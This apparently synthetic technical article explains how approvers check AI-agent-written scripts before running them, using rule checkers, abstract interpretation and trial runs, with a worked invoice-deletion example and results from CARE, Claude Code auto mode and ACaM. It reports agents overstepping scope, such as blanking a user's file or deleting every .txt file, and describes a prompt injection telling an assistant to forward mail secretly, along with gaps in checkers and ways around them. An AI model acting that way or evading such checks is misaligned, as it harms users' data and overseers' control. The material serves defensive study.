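# Predicting what an AI-generated script will do before it runs: symbolic execution, abstract interpretation and trial runs

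## What predicting a script's effects involves

Predicting a script's effects means working out what it will do before it runs. An *effect* is anything a script does outside its own memory, such as reading, writing or deleting files, sending data, calling a service or spending money. A script that adds two numbers has no effect in this sense unless it also does something like save the sum to disk. The methods come from program analysis, a branch of computer science in which researchers have worked since the 1970s on finding faults in software before they do damage. They have a newer use because AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools, often act by writing a short script or a shell command (a line of instructions to the operating system). An *approver*, which can be a person, a set of rules or another model, has to decide whether that script may run.

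### Scripts as the form in which agents act

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex search repositories, edit files, install dependencies, run tests and invoke shell commands, according to *CARE* (2026), a paper on checking such commands before they run. When OpenAI introduced function calling in 2023, the model filled in the arguments for a named function and the application made the call. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) was an early proposal to make executable code the standard form of action instead. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the practice, describes code as the medium between a model and its harness, the surrounding software that executes the procedures the model proposes and supplies tools, memory and permission limits.

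If an agent writes its whole plan as a program, an approver can examine the plan before any of it runs. An agent that calls tools one at a time gives its approver much less to examine, since each call takes effect before the model has chosen the next. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), the computer scientist Erik Meijer calls the whole-program approach "generate, verify, then execute". In his example, an assistant has one tool for fetching mail and one for sending it, and a hostile message in the inbox tells it to forward a summary of everything to an outside address and keep quiet about it. An assistant that decides step by step may obey. A program that the model wrote before reading any mail contains no such step, and if a malicious tool description has added one, a check can find it before any message is sent.

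Meijer also reviews simpler safeguards. Auditing the logs reveals a leak only after it has happened. A pop-up before each tool call wears people down until they click "Allow" without reading. A monitor that aborts the agent limits the harm, but by then the agent has already read the private mail. In AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), the write-up of a conference talk, Meijer recounts how Claude Code blanked one of his source files with a Perl command while he wasn't paying attention. An agent can delete files or empty an account and then return an acceptable answer, so checking the final answer doesn't reveal what the agent did before it. Postponing execution is not enough either, because the approver must be able to inspect the plan's operations one by one, which is impossible if the plan is a sealed package that can only be run.

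When a script calls a language model partway through, an analysis has to allow for any reply the model might give. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) gives one measurement of how often agents write such scripts. Its system, Baya, turns a user's request into a program that fixes the control flow before any website content comes in. Of 627 generated programs, 13 contained a call to a language model at run time, and 11 made that call. The other 614 were entirely ordinary code. Baya uses such calls only where deterministic code is not enough, so other agents may well make more of them.

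A prediction also covers only the script that the approver saw, and must be redone if the agent later edits even one line. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, point out that an agent may revise its plans or generated code as it goes, whereas program analysis has usually assumed a fixed text.

### The invoice script

Suppose a finance department asks an agent to go through one month's invoices, report the large ones to the auditors, and clear away the archive folder of any month that turns out to have none. The agent writes this:

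```python
import os, shutil, sys, requests
from settings import BILLING_URL, AUDIT_URL

month, archive_dir = sys.argv[1], sys.argv[2]
auth = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + os.environ["BILLING_TOKEN"]}
count, page = 0, 1
while page:
    reply = requests.get(BILLING_URL, headers=auth,
                         params={"month": month, "page": page}).json()
    for invoice in reply["invoices"]:
        count += 1
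        if invoice["amount"] > 10_000:
            requests.post(AUDIT_URL, json=invoice)
    page = reply.get("next")
if count == 0:
    shutil.rmtree(os.path.join(archive_dir, month))
```

The `settings` file holds two fixed addresses, one for the billing API (the interface through which programs query the billing service) and one for the auditors. `BILLING_TOKEN` is a secret key that the script reads from its environment, the set of named values that the operating system passes to a program. The loop requests one page of invoices after another until a reply has no `next`, and posts every invoice above $10,000 to the audit address. If no invoices came back at all, the last line calls `shutil.rmtree` on the month's folder, which deletes the folder and everything in it, according to the Python documentation.

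With `2026-11` and `/srv/archive` as arguments, the folder at risk is `/srv/archive/2026-11`, as intended. But `month` can easily be empty. If another script passes `"$MONTH"` and nobody has set that variable, the argument is an empty string and the shell reports no error. Python's *gh-77607*, a revision of the official documentation for `os.path.join`, explains that when the last part is empty, the joined path ends in a separator. The path is then `/srv/archive/`, and the script deletes the archive of every month.

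Each function works as documented, so a quick reading tends to miss the fault. The fault also takes effect only if the billing API returns no invoices when the month in the query is empty. If the API instead treated an empty month as "all months", it would return many invoices and the archive would survive. The script's text does not determine which will happen.

According to the same documentation, if a later part is an absolute path, one that starts from the root of the file system, Python discards everything before it. If the month is `/home/ana`, Python drops `archive_dir` and the script targets Ana's home folder.

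### What an approver would ask

A *path* through a program (not a file path) is one route from start to finish, determined by the outcome of every branch and loop test. The invoice script takes a path that ends in a deletion if the first reply is empty and has no `next`. One small invoice leads to a path with no deletion and no post, and one large invoice leads to a path with a post. The number of paths grows very quickly with the number of invoices and pages. The path a run takes depends on the two arguments and the billing service's replies. The state of the machine also matters, since the same command can do different things in two folders.

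An approver would want answers to at least these questions:

- What can it delete? At most one directory tree, the one at `os.path.join(archive_dir, month)`, and only if `count` is still zero after the loop. How large that tree is depends on `month`.
- What leaves the machine? The token and the month go to the billing API with every request. The complete record of each invoice above $10,000 goes to the audit address, including whatever names and bank details the record contains.
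- How many calls will it make? One per page, plus one per large invoice. Three pages with 40 large invoices among them make 43 calls. The script itself sets no upper limit.
- Does it stop? Only if some reply lacks a `next`. If the service keeps returning the same page number, the script fetches that page for ever and reports its large invoices to the auditors again on each round. Neither call sets a time limit, so a server that accepts the connection and then stays silent can also hold it up indefinitely.

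The answers depend on what the approver is approving. In a single call with `month` already set to `2026-11`, the dangerous values are ruled out, and only the replies and the state of the disk are unknown. Before allowing the script to run every month with whatever argument another program supplies, the approver has to consider every string that `month` could be.

The approver must also have settled what counts as harm, which is harder than it looks. Meijer describes an agent that has to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` and has a tool that accepts patterns. It deletes `*.txt`, because one call is shorter than two. If the requirement is only that the two files be gone afterwards, this plan meets it. The remedy is a *frame condition*, a clause which demands that everything else stay as it was:

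for every file *f* other than `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`: *f* exists afterwards if and only if *f* existed before.

Such a clause needs careful wording, as the invoice script shows. The run that destroys the archive satisfies "Nothing outside `os.path.join(archive_dir, month)` may change", because when `month` is empty, the whole archive lies inside that path. The same run violates "No other month's folder may change". An analysis can only compare behaviour with the condition it is given, so even a good tool will miss harm that a loosely worded condition allows.

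### Three ways of answering

Patrick Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* draws every possible run of a program as a curve and marks the harmful states as a forbidden zone. The approver wants to know whether any curve enters the zone. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no tool can answer such questions about behaviour correctly for every program. Each tool must therefore give up coverage (it overlooks some runs), precision (it warns of runs that cannot happen) or generality (it handles only some programs or some questions).

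The limit rules out a single analyser that is right about every program, but analysers can and do settle the question for large classes of programs, as Bertrand Meyer notes about termination in *Soundness and Completeness*. A sixteen-line script is a far better candidate for such analysis than an operating system.

One approach is to summarise all runs at once. The analysis replaces exact values with coarser descriptions, such as "`count` is zero or more", and computes with those. The result is an *over-approximation*, a description that includes every behaviour the script can have and perhaps some it cannot. An analysis is *sound* if, under its stated assumptions, it never misses a behaviour of the kind it is designed to detect. Cousot pictures the runs as curves and the analysis as a band wide enough to contain them all. If the band stays clear of the forbidden zone, so does every run.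 The drawback is the *false alarm*, a warning about behaviour that the script cannot have or that does no harm. For example, if the billing service holds 212 invoices for November, an analysis that records only "`count` is zero or more" still warns that November's folder may be deleted. If `month` is unknown, the analysis has to warn that the script may delete any folder it has permission to delete, and this warning is correct because of the trap with absolute paths.

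Another way is to solve for the inputs that produce a particular run. The analysis follows one path through the script, here the one to the `rmtree` line, and collects the conditions that inputs and replies must meet for the script to take it. It then passes these to a *solver*, a program that finds values satisfying a formula or shows that there are none. For example, a solver can find that an empty string for `month` makes the joined path equal to the archive's. This gives an approver a specific input to try, which is more useful than a general warning. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* that, in theory, exploring every path this way would miss nothing and raise no false alarms for any decidable question. They add that this is unlikely to scale beyond small applications. Even the small invoice script has an unlimited number of paths,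 because there is no upper limit on the number of pages.

The most direct way to predict a script's effects is to run it once on a copy of its environment and see what changes. That run covers only one path through the script. A trial with `2026-11` and a billing service that returns three invoices deletes nothing and looks harmless. With an empty `month` and an empty reply, the script deletes the copied archive, which shows the danger without further analysis. But the trial reveals this only if someone thinks to test that case.

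| Way of answering | Runs it covers | Can it miss harm? | Can it raise false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise all runs (abstract interpretation) | All possible runs, plus some impossible ones | No, while its assumptions hold | Yes, often |
| Solve for particular runs (symbolic execution) | One path at a time, with all the inputs that lead down it | Yes, on any path it does not reach | Yes, if its stand-in for a service gives replies that the real one never would |
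| Run it once on a copy (trial run) | A single run | Yes, in every other run | Yes, if the copy differs from the real environment |

There is some reason to doubt the "no" in the top row. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by program-analysis researchers, reports that every realistic whole-program tool its signatories knew of made deliberately unsound choices. A typical tool over-approximates most of a language but treats a few awkward features as if they did nothing. One of these is `eval`, which executes a string as code. The manifesto is about tools for ordinary software, written mostly by people, but an agent can also write `eval`, so an approver needs to know which features the analyser skips.

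False alarms also make an analyser less useful. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, imagines an analysis that returns 1,000 warnings, of which 10 are real bugs, and doubts that anyone could use it. Its precision, which Bertrand Meyer defines as the share of reported violations that are real, is 1%. Meyer considers a missed error worse than a false alarm in principle, but observes that in practice false alarms doom an analyser because people stop reading its reports. For an agent's script, the seriousness of a missed error depends largely on whether anyone can undo the effect. Barke and Murali distinguish wrong turns, from which an agent can still recover, from steps such as sending an email or committing a deletion, which nothing later in the run can repair. Failing to ask before `rmtree` can destroy the department's archive, while a needless question takes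 a minute of the approver's time.

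## Reading the script against rules

Comparing a script's text with a list of rules is the way of checking it that takes the least computation. A program lists the operations that the script names, then allows the script, refuses it or escalates it to a person or a model for a decision. The comparison usually takes milliseconds or less, and coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do some version of it before they run shell commands.

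### From text to verdict

The first step is to parse the script into a *syntax tree*, a structure in which each call, test or assignment is a node with its parts beneath it. The last two lines of the invoice script become:

```
if
├── test: count == 0
└── body: call shutil.rmtree
          └── argument: call os.path.join
                        ├── archive_dir
                        └── month
```

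A rule applied to the syntax tree matches only real calls to `rmtree` and can check their arguments, whereas a text search would also flag a comment that mentions the word. Linters such as ShellCheck also parse scripts, but they look for coding mistakes and don't decide whether a command should run.

The checker then normalises the script, converting different spellings of an operation to a single form. In Python this mostly means tracing imports. If a script imports `shutil.rmtree` under the name `clear`, the checker has to restore the original name. For shell commands, normalisation includes removing harmless prefixes. Anthropic's Claude Code strips the prefixes listed in its documentation before matching a command against the rules, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`.

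The checker then walks the tree and lists the calls, file paths and network hosts. The invoice script contains no literal path and no host name, so the list has gaps:

| Operation | As written in the script | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a directory tree | `shutil.rmtree(os.path.join(archive_dir, month))` | Which tree |
| Network request | `requests.get(BILLING_URL, ...)` | The host, unless the checker also reads the `settings` file |
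| Network request | `requests.post(AUDIT_URL, json=invoice)` | The host, and what an invoice contains |
| Read a secret | `os.environ["BILLING_TOKEN"]` | Only the key's value |

Suppose the department's rules allow requests to its own two addresses and require a person to review every deletion of a directory tree. The checker escalates the script and reports one delete call and two network calls, but it can't determine what the script will delete. It gives the same report whether `month` will be `2026-11` or empty, because the script's text is the same. A rule that refused all such deletions would protect the archive, but it would also block every correct run.

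Rule sets differ in how they settle conflicts and in what they do when no rule matches. In Codex, the strictest matching rule wins, according to OpenAI's *Rules* documentation. Claude Code likewise checks its "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow". *Parallax* (2026) describes a rule file that escalates any action it does not cover. A typical file has 50 to 200 rules and settles most actions in under a millisecond. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenCode instead allows everything inside the project folder by default, except a few sensitive actions. OpenCode also parses every shell command into a syntax tree, works out which paths the file-handling commands refer to, and prompts the user if any are outside the project. An agent that tried to run `rm -r /srv/archive/2026-11` while working on a project in another folder would trigger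 this prompt.

### CARE, a checker that scores commands

*CARE* measures how well a check of this kind works on single shell commands. Its checker, also called CARE, has three stages. The first normalises the command without running anything. The second parses the result and gives it four scores between 0 and 1:

- *Meaning* depends on what kind of command it is. Reading a file scores 0, fetching from the network 0.40 and outright destruction 1.
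- *Path* depends on where the command acts and whether it writes there. Reading an ordinary file in the system folder `/etc` scores 0.10, while writing to one scores 0.70.
- *Pattern* comes from 139 rules for known dangerous idioms, most of them drawn from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.
- *Structure* reflects risky syntax, such as feeding one command's output to an interpreter that will execute it.

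CARE then combines them:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

The system allows commands that score below 0.15, warns about those from 0.15 up to 0.35, and refuses those at 0.35 or above. In one of the paper's examples, a command copies a folder to another server with `rsync`. It scores 0.40 for meaning, 0.75 for pattern and zero on everything else. After weighting, the total is 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345, just below the threshold for refusal.

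The third stage handles the warnings. Each score contributes at most 0.3, so no single score can cause a refusal. CARE therefore turns a warning into a refusal if one piece of evidence is strong enough, for example if the command touches a file of secret keys. It passes the remaining warnings to a language model that is instructed to refuse when in doubt. The model allowed the harmless `rsync` command.

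The main test has 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. The researchers kept closely related commands out of both the tuning set and the test set, so that CARE could not score well by recognising near-copies. It blocked 167 of the dangerous commands and 3 of the safe ones. Its *recall*, the share of dangerous commands that it caught, is 167/220, or 75.9%. Of the 170 commands it blocked, 167 were dangerous, a precision of 98.2%. *F1* combines recall and precision as their harmonic mean:

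F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.982 × 0.759 / (0.982 + 0.759) ≈ 0.856

| Check | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | F1 | Mean time | Realised harm on the attack set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.27% | 0.00% | 29.46% | 0.01 ms | 72.67% |
| Language model judging every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 73.09% | 45.90 ms | 51.33% |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier | 82.27% | 45.90% | 65.58% | 17.25 ms | 26.33% |
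| CARE without its model judge | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99% | 0.34 ms | 37.33% |
| Full CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 85.64% | 2.32 ms | 52.50% |

F1 alone can mislead, because a checker that blocked every command would be useless but still score 57% on this test, nearly twice as much as the 22 text patterns. The mix of commands matters too, because 40% of the test commands are dangerous, far more than in real work. *CARE* calculates what would happen if one command in a hundred were dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, the full version would stop about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of its refusals would be mistaken.

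In the version without the model, which blocks everything it warns about, tightening the first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raises recall to 96.8% but also blocks 23.1% of safe commands. Most of the accuracy comes from the scores for meaning and path. Removing the meaning score lowers F1 from 84.99% to 58.31%, and removing the path score lowers it to 68.04%. Removing the syntax tree and its structure score lowers F1 by only 1.79 points.

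The 549 commands come mainly from public security test suites and a corpus of everyday shell commands, so they are weak evidence about what agents write. A separate test used 600 commands that Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight coding model, wrote in response to malicious requests. The researchers ran them in an isolated container and measured *realised harm*, the share that the checker let through and that then ran successfully. With no checker, the figure was 74.83%. CARE without its model judge halved it to 37.33%, but full CARE lowered it only to 52.50%, because the model approved commands that the rules had flagged. This may be because the same Qwen model both wrote and judged the commands. *CARE* leaves other pairings to future work. Realised harm is a rough measure, since a command can run successfully without doing much damage.

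### Accepting only what can be checked

Another approach is to accept only programs that are simple enough to check. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) compares a Python script's syntax tree with a list of permitted constructs, packages and functions. It rejects unlisted calls and imports, along with obvious infinite loops such as `while True`. If the script passes, STELP translates it into a version with added controls, such as time limits on calls to outside tools, and runs that version.

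STELP blocked all 470 unsafe samples in its test and allowed 98.1% of the 164 safe ones. The samples were short programming exercises, and a language model had inserted the faults. The researchers had also limited the permitted list to the fewest permissions the safe samples needed. A perfect block rate on such exercises is weak evidence about scripts that need files and a network. Some checks also happen only during execution. In one example, a script calls permitted tools, including one that writes to a database, and then tries to open a network connection on its last line. STELP stops it there, after the earlier calls have already run.

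In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) check the short Python programs that their agent writes to query drug databases. They allow only a subset of Python, which excludes unbounded loops and anything that executes text as code. If a program fails the check, the agent uses a fixed retrieval function instead. The invoice script would fail because `while page:` is an unbounded loop. The agent would have to rewrite it as a loop with a maximum of, say, 100 rounds, which would also limit the number of page requests.

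Codex applies a similar idea to the shell. It splits a command line into separate commands only if the line consists of plain words and simple connectors such as `&&`. If the line contains variables, wildcards, redirections or loops, Codex applies the rules to the whole line as one command, without trying to interpret it.

### Who answers the prompts

When a rule escalates a command, the user usually gets a prompt to approve or refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Since most commands are harmless, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from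 about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Auto mode*, in which a language model approves or blocks commands instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Rules first allow file reads and edits inside the project. A language model then classifies the remaining actions, including shell commands. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or tool output, which could contain hostile instructions. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision on each action, then reasons more slowly about any it flagged.

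On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. That is only about nine misses, so the true rate could be much higher or lower, but these actions came from an agent doing real work, which makes them better evidence for an approver than most of CARE's test commands. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. The safety company Apollo Research later attacked the classifier, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

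OpenAI uses the same approach with Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex normally works.

### Names without values

A rule can match the names in a command, but not the values those names will have or the code they refer to. An agent would run the invoice script with a command like `python invoices.py 2026-11 /srv/archive`, which contains no delete call. A rule that lets the agent run `python` freely also lets it run this script or any other. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, Claude Code's permission rules likewise place no limit on what a shell process does once it has started.

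Such broad rules are common. According to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing any script in a language such as Python. Auto mode sets these rules aside because otherwise the commands that can do the most damage would never reach the classifier.

Narrower rules also have gaps. In its documentation, Anthropic calls patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments "fragile" and warns that a rule against a program covers only the form in which Claude usually writes the command. A published vulnerability in an earlier version of Claude Code let attackers bypass such checks.

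Many requirements can't be written as a pattern. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security instructions written for Claude Code in ordinary language and estimated how many Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce. An automated classifier put the share at 16.6%, and human annotators' labels supported a lower figure. Often a pattern could name the right command, path or domain but not the condition attached to it. Instructions such as "never commit secrets" depend on what a file contains, which permission patterns don't inspect. Similarly, the finance department could write a rule naming the audit address, but not one limiting the posts to invoices above $10,000.

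A checker can do better by opening `invoices.py` and analysing the code. It also has to open `settings`, since importing that file runs any code in it. Claude Code's classifier does part of this, because it is instructed to evaluate a script the agent has written before the agent runs it. It could find the `rmtree` call that way but could not predict whether the call will run, since that depends on the billing service's replies.

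## Abstract interpretation and its false alarms

A rule check can find the `rmtree` call in the invoice script, but not the values that `month` and `count` will have. *Abstract interpretation* approximates these values by summarising all runs at once. An analyser goes through the script statement by statement, much as Python would, but uses summaries in place of exact values. Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot set out the general theory in 1977.

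### Computing with summaries

An *abstract domain* is the set of summaries that an analyser can use. For numbers, a common choice is intervals, where [0, 5] stands for every whole number from 0 to 5. Most domains also have a summary that covers every value, called *top* (⊤), and one that covers none, called *bottom* (⊥). If a variable's summary is ⊥ at some point in the script, no run can reach that point.

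Each kind of statement has a *transfer function*, a rule that turns the summaries before the statement into the summaries after it. For example, `count += 1` turns [0, 5] into [1, 6]. If `count` is in [0, 5] at the test `count == 0`, the analyser continues with [0, 0] in one branch and [1, 5] in the other. Where branches meet again, it *joins* their summaries by taking the smallest summary that covers both. The join of [0, 0] and [5, 5] is [0, 5], which includes 1, 2, 3 and 4. No run produces those values, so a warning based on one of them would be a false alarm.

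The condition for soundness is short. Let γ(*a*) be the set of actual values that a summary *a* stands for, so that γ([0, 5]) = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. Let *f* be an operation on actual values and *g* its transfer function. Then *g* is sound if, for every summary *a*,

{ *f*(*x*) : *x* ∈ γ(*a*) } ⊆ γ(*g*(*a*))

The new summary must cover every result the real operation can give. If all the transfer functions meet this condition and every join covers both of its inputs, a variable's summary at each point includes every value the variable can have there.

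Loops need more work, because the summary at the top of a loop depends on the summary at the bottom. The invoice script takes its next page number from the billing service's reply, so an analyser with no information about the service would have to set `page` to ⊤ after one round. Suppose the department tells it that the service numbers pages in order, so that `next` is either missing or one more than the current page. A missing `next` ends the loop, which leaves these values inside it:

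| Round | `page` inside the loop | `next`, if present | What the analyser does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1, 1] | [2, 2] | Joins the two |
| 2 | [1, 2] | [2, 3] | Sees the upper end growing and widens |
| 3 | [1, ∞) | [2, ∞) | Joins again, finds no change and stops |

Without the step in round 2, the upper end would grow by one each round and the analysis would never finish. When a bound keeps growing, *widening* replaces it with infinity. The next round then changes nothing, so the analyser has reached a *fixed point* and can stop. The widened bound is often looser than it needs to be. If the loop began `while page and page <= 100`, the analyser would still set the upper end to infinity first, but one more round without widening would lower it to 101, which a cost estimate could use.

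The interval for `count` grows in the same way, from [0, 0] to [0, 1] and then to [0, ∞). After the loop, the test `count == 0` reduces it to [0, 0]. Since this isn't ⊥, the analyser has to warn that the script may delete a folder, even in a month with 212 invoices. A more precise numeric domain would not remove this false alarm, because the number of invoices is in the billing service's database, not in the script.

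### Which folder the script deletes

Strings need a separate domain. A simple one keeps only the beginning of a string, so `/srv/archive/…` stands for every string that starts with those characters. Suppose the analyser has established that `archive_dir` is `/srv/archive` but has no information about `month`.

The transfer function for `os.path.join` must cover two cases. If `month` is a relative path, the result starts with `/srv/archive/`, and the rest may be empty, so the possible targets include the archive itself. If `month` is an absolute path, Python discards `archive_dir`, and the result can be any string that starts with `/`. The join of the two cases keeps only their common prefix, the first slash. The analyser therefore warns, correctly, that the script may delete any folder it has permission to delete.

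An analyser can also miss a deletion if it treats the prefix summary as proof of location. If `month` is `../../home`, the summary is still correct because the joined string starts with `/srv/archive/`, but each `..` moves up one folder, so the path leads to `/home`. To stay sound, the analyser must either work out where each `..` leads or treat the location as unknown.

Now suppose that the agent adds a check before the loop:

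```python
import re
if not re.fullmatch("[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}", month):
    sys.exit("month must have the form YYYY-MM")
```

The script now stops unless `month` consists of four digits, a hyphen and two digits. This excludes the empty string, absolute paths and `..`, but the prefix domain can't represent the restriction. Both `2026-11` and `1999-01` pass the check, and they have different first characters, so the summary of `month` after the check is still "any string". The analyser therefore gives the same warning as before, which is now a false alarm.

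A domain that summarises strings as patterns can keep what the check established. It records `month` as `[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}` and the joined path as `/srv/archive/[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}`. Every string that fits the path pattern names a single folder directly inside the archive, so the analyser has proved that the deletion can't reach anything else, provided that `/srv/archive` is not a link to another place. The script could still delete the right month's folder for a bad reason, such as a fault that makes the billing service return an empty list.

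Patterns take more computation than prefixes. They can also grow each time a loop adds to a string, so they need a widening rule too. The extra work is often worthwhile for scripts that handle files. Shell analysers such as SaSh also use a string domain.

### Comparing effects with a declared set

Once an analyser has a summary of every argument, it can list the script's possible effects and compare them with the effects that the approver has agreed to. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes this check for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Each skill has a manifest that declares its capabilities, such as network access or writing files. For each script *p*, the check requires

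*E*(*p*) ⊆ *Ê*(*p*) ⊆ *D*

where *E*(*p*) is the set of effects the script can really have, *Ê*(*p*) is the analyser's list and *D* is the declared set. The first inclusion holds if the analyser is sound. The analyser tests the second. If both hold, no run can have an undeclared effect.

Each entry on the list pairs a capability with a summary of its argument. Calling `requests.get(u)` adds network access to whatever hosts may appear in `u`. Starting another program adds ⊤, meaning any effect, unless the analyser has also examined that program. Calling `eval` adds ⊤ for the whole script, so the script fails the check against any realistic declaration.

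For the invoice script, the department could declare network access to its two addresses and deletion of paths that fit `/srv/archive/[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}`. The original script fails because it may delete any path. The version with the extra check passes if the analyser uses patterns, and fails if it uses prefixes. If the declaration were only "may delete files", the original would pass too. Metere's formal definition of containment has this weakness because it compares only the names of capabilities, but the worked example also compares hosts and folders.

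In that example, a skill fetches web pages from one site and summarises them. The analyser finds that the skill's script also writes to a cache folder, which the manifest doesn't mention. The operator can then declare the write or change the script. The published code is a demonstration with 53 unit tests and one sample skill, and Metere does not measure how many effects the analyser misses or how often it raises false alarms on real skills. The published analyser also searches the script's text for patterns instead of computing with summaries, so it is more like a rule checker than the method the paper describes.

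The proposal depends on the first inclusion. Metere assumes that existing analysers produce a sound set of effects for mainstream scripting languages, and names Semgrep, CodeQL and Pyright as tools to build on. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), a paper on malicious skills, lists Semgrep and CodeQL among tools that support security audits through pattern matching, queries and code graphs. Such tools can find many faults even if they don't cover every run.

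Semgrep's *data flow overview* lists "No soundness guarantees" among the tool's design trade-offs and states that users should expect both missed problems and false alarms. Semgrep ignores what `eval` and similar functions do to the program's state. It also skips constructs it doesn't support and continues without reporting a failure. An approver who relied on the result could therefore allow a script with an undeclared deletion that the analysis missed.

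### Code that an analyser cannot follow

In a scripting language, a program can decide while it runs which code to run next. Python's `eval` and `exec` allow this, and so does `getattr(shutil, name)`, which returns `rmtree` if `name` is `"rmtree"`. A dynamic import loads whichever module a string names. An analyser can't determine the effect of these operations if it can't determine the string. Yao, Gu and Yan (2026) add in *PyFlow* that almost any Python operation can raise an exception, and that even looking up an object's attribute can run code.

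Many Python libraries contain compiled C code, which an analyser of Python source can't read. Someone has to summarise what each compiled function does, and the analysis misses any effect the summary leaves out. JavaScript's `eval` and computed property names are also hard to analyse, and even a JavaScript analyser built on a formal definition of the language left out `eval`. In a shell script, the name of the command itself can come from a variable.

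Yao and colleagues built PyFlow, a framework for analysing Python across function calls, and compared it with eight other tools, including CodeQL, Pysa and Semgrep. PyFlow had the best overall recall and F1 on a synthetic benchmark. That makes it a good bug finder, but soundness is a stricter standard. Mopsa, an abstract interpreter from Antoine Miné's group at Sorbonne University, aims for soundness on Python, including some programs that call C code. It looks for errors that would crash a program, so an approver would still need to add summaries for deletions and network calls.

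A sound analyser can always treat an unresolved construct as ⊤, but it then raises a false alarm for every harmless use. These false alarms may be tolerable for agent-written scripts, because an approver can send a short script back and the agent can usually rewrite it in seconds, whereas removing `eval` from old software takes a programmer's time. Metere cites earlier work for the view that such constructs are rare in well-maintained skills, but gives no count.

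*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), an analyser for the Python code of AI agents, marks any construct it can't resolve as UNKNOWN, so that it doesn't pass as safe. It doesn't cover native code, code that modifies itself or code written to evade analysis. It is meant to find what an agent's tools can do, regardless of how the tools are described. In the paper's example, one tool fetches news with a secret token and leaves the token in a dictionary that other tools share. Each tool looks harmless alone, but the token leaks when another tool sends the dictionary to a preferences server.

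ACaM first uses program analysis to trace how data moves and establish what it can from the code. A language model is then used for questions that depend on meaning, such as whether a test on a variable is a permission check. The model can't overrule facts established by the program analysis. Both label data as public, internal or secret, and if their labels differ, ACaM keeps the more sensitive one. A mistake by the model can therefore add a false alarm but can't hide a secret that the program analysis has identified.

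ACaM identified the capabilities of 24 hand-annotated agents with an average F1 of 98.3%. The researchers also planted chains of tool calls that leaked data, and scored each method on how well it reconstructed them. ACaM scored 0.980. The best method that used only a language model scored 0.903, and no method that used only program analysis scored above 0.342. In 43 unmodified agents, the researchers manually confirmed 123 paths that could run code or expose credentials, and they wrote working exploits for ten of ACaM's findings. These results concern the tools built into agents, and scripts that an agent writes during a task may contain different constructs.

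### ABash and the shell

In *ABASH* (2007), Mazurak and Zdancewic applied abstract interpretation to scripts for bash, the usual Linux shell. They were looking for a fault that Python doesn't have. Bash splits an unquoted variable's value at each space, so one file name can become several when the script runs.

ABash summarises each expression by the number of words it may turn into, as a subset of {0, 1, 2+}, together with a label for whether outsiders can influence it. A literal piece of text has the summary {1}. An unknown variable has {0, 1, 2+}. When a script places two pieces side by side, ABash takes the larger number from each possible pair:

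{0, 1, 2+} ⊕ {1} = {max(0, 1), max(1, 1), max(2+, 1)} = {1, 2+}

So `$IMAGE/var/tmp` may become one word or several. ABash can't determine which the programmer intended, but it treats pieces joined with a slash as meant to form a single path, so it gives a warning.

That warning revealed a serious fault in GeDI, a tool for managing disk images. One of its example scripts adds the user's argument to `IMAGE` and then runs `rm -rf $IMAGE/var/tmp`. If `IMAGE` starts as `/disks` and the user passes the single argument `a /home b`, Bash splits the result into `/disks/a`, `/home` and `b/var/tmp`, and `rm` deletes all three. If an administrator had set the script up to run with full privileges, any user allowed to call it could delete any file on the machine.

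ABash handles loops more crudely than interval widening does. It goes through the loop body once to find out which variables change, then analyses it again with those variables unknown. It treats the output of every command as arbitrary text and warns at every use of `eval`. Its developers make no promise of soundness, because they expected that a fully sound analysis of bash would overwhelm users with warnings. They tested it on two sets of scripts written by people:

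| Result | 49 scripts from public repositories | 60 Ubuntu start-up scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts with real word-splitting bugs | 20 | 0 |
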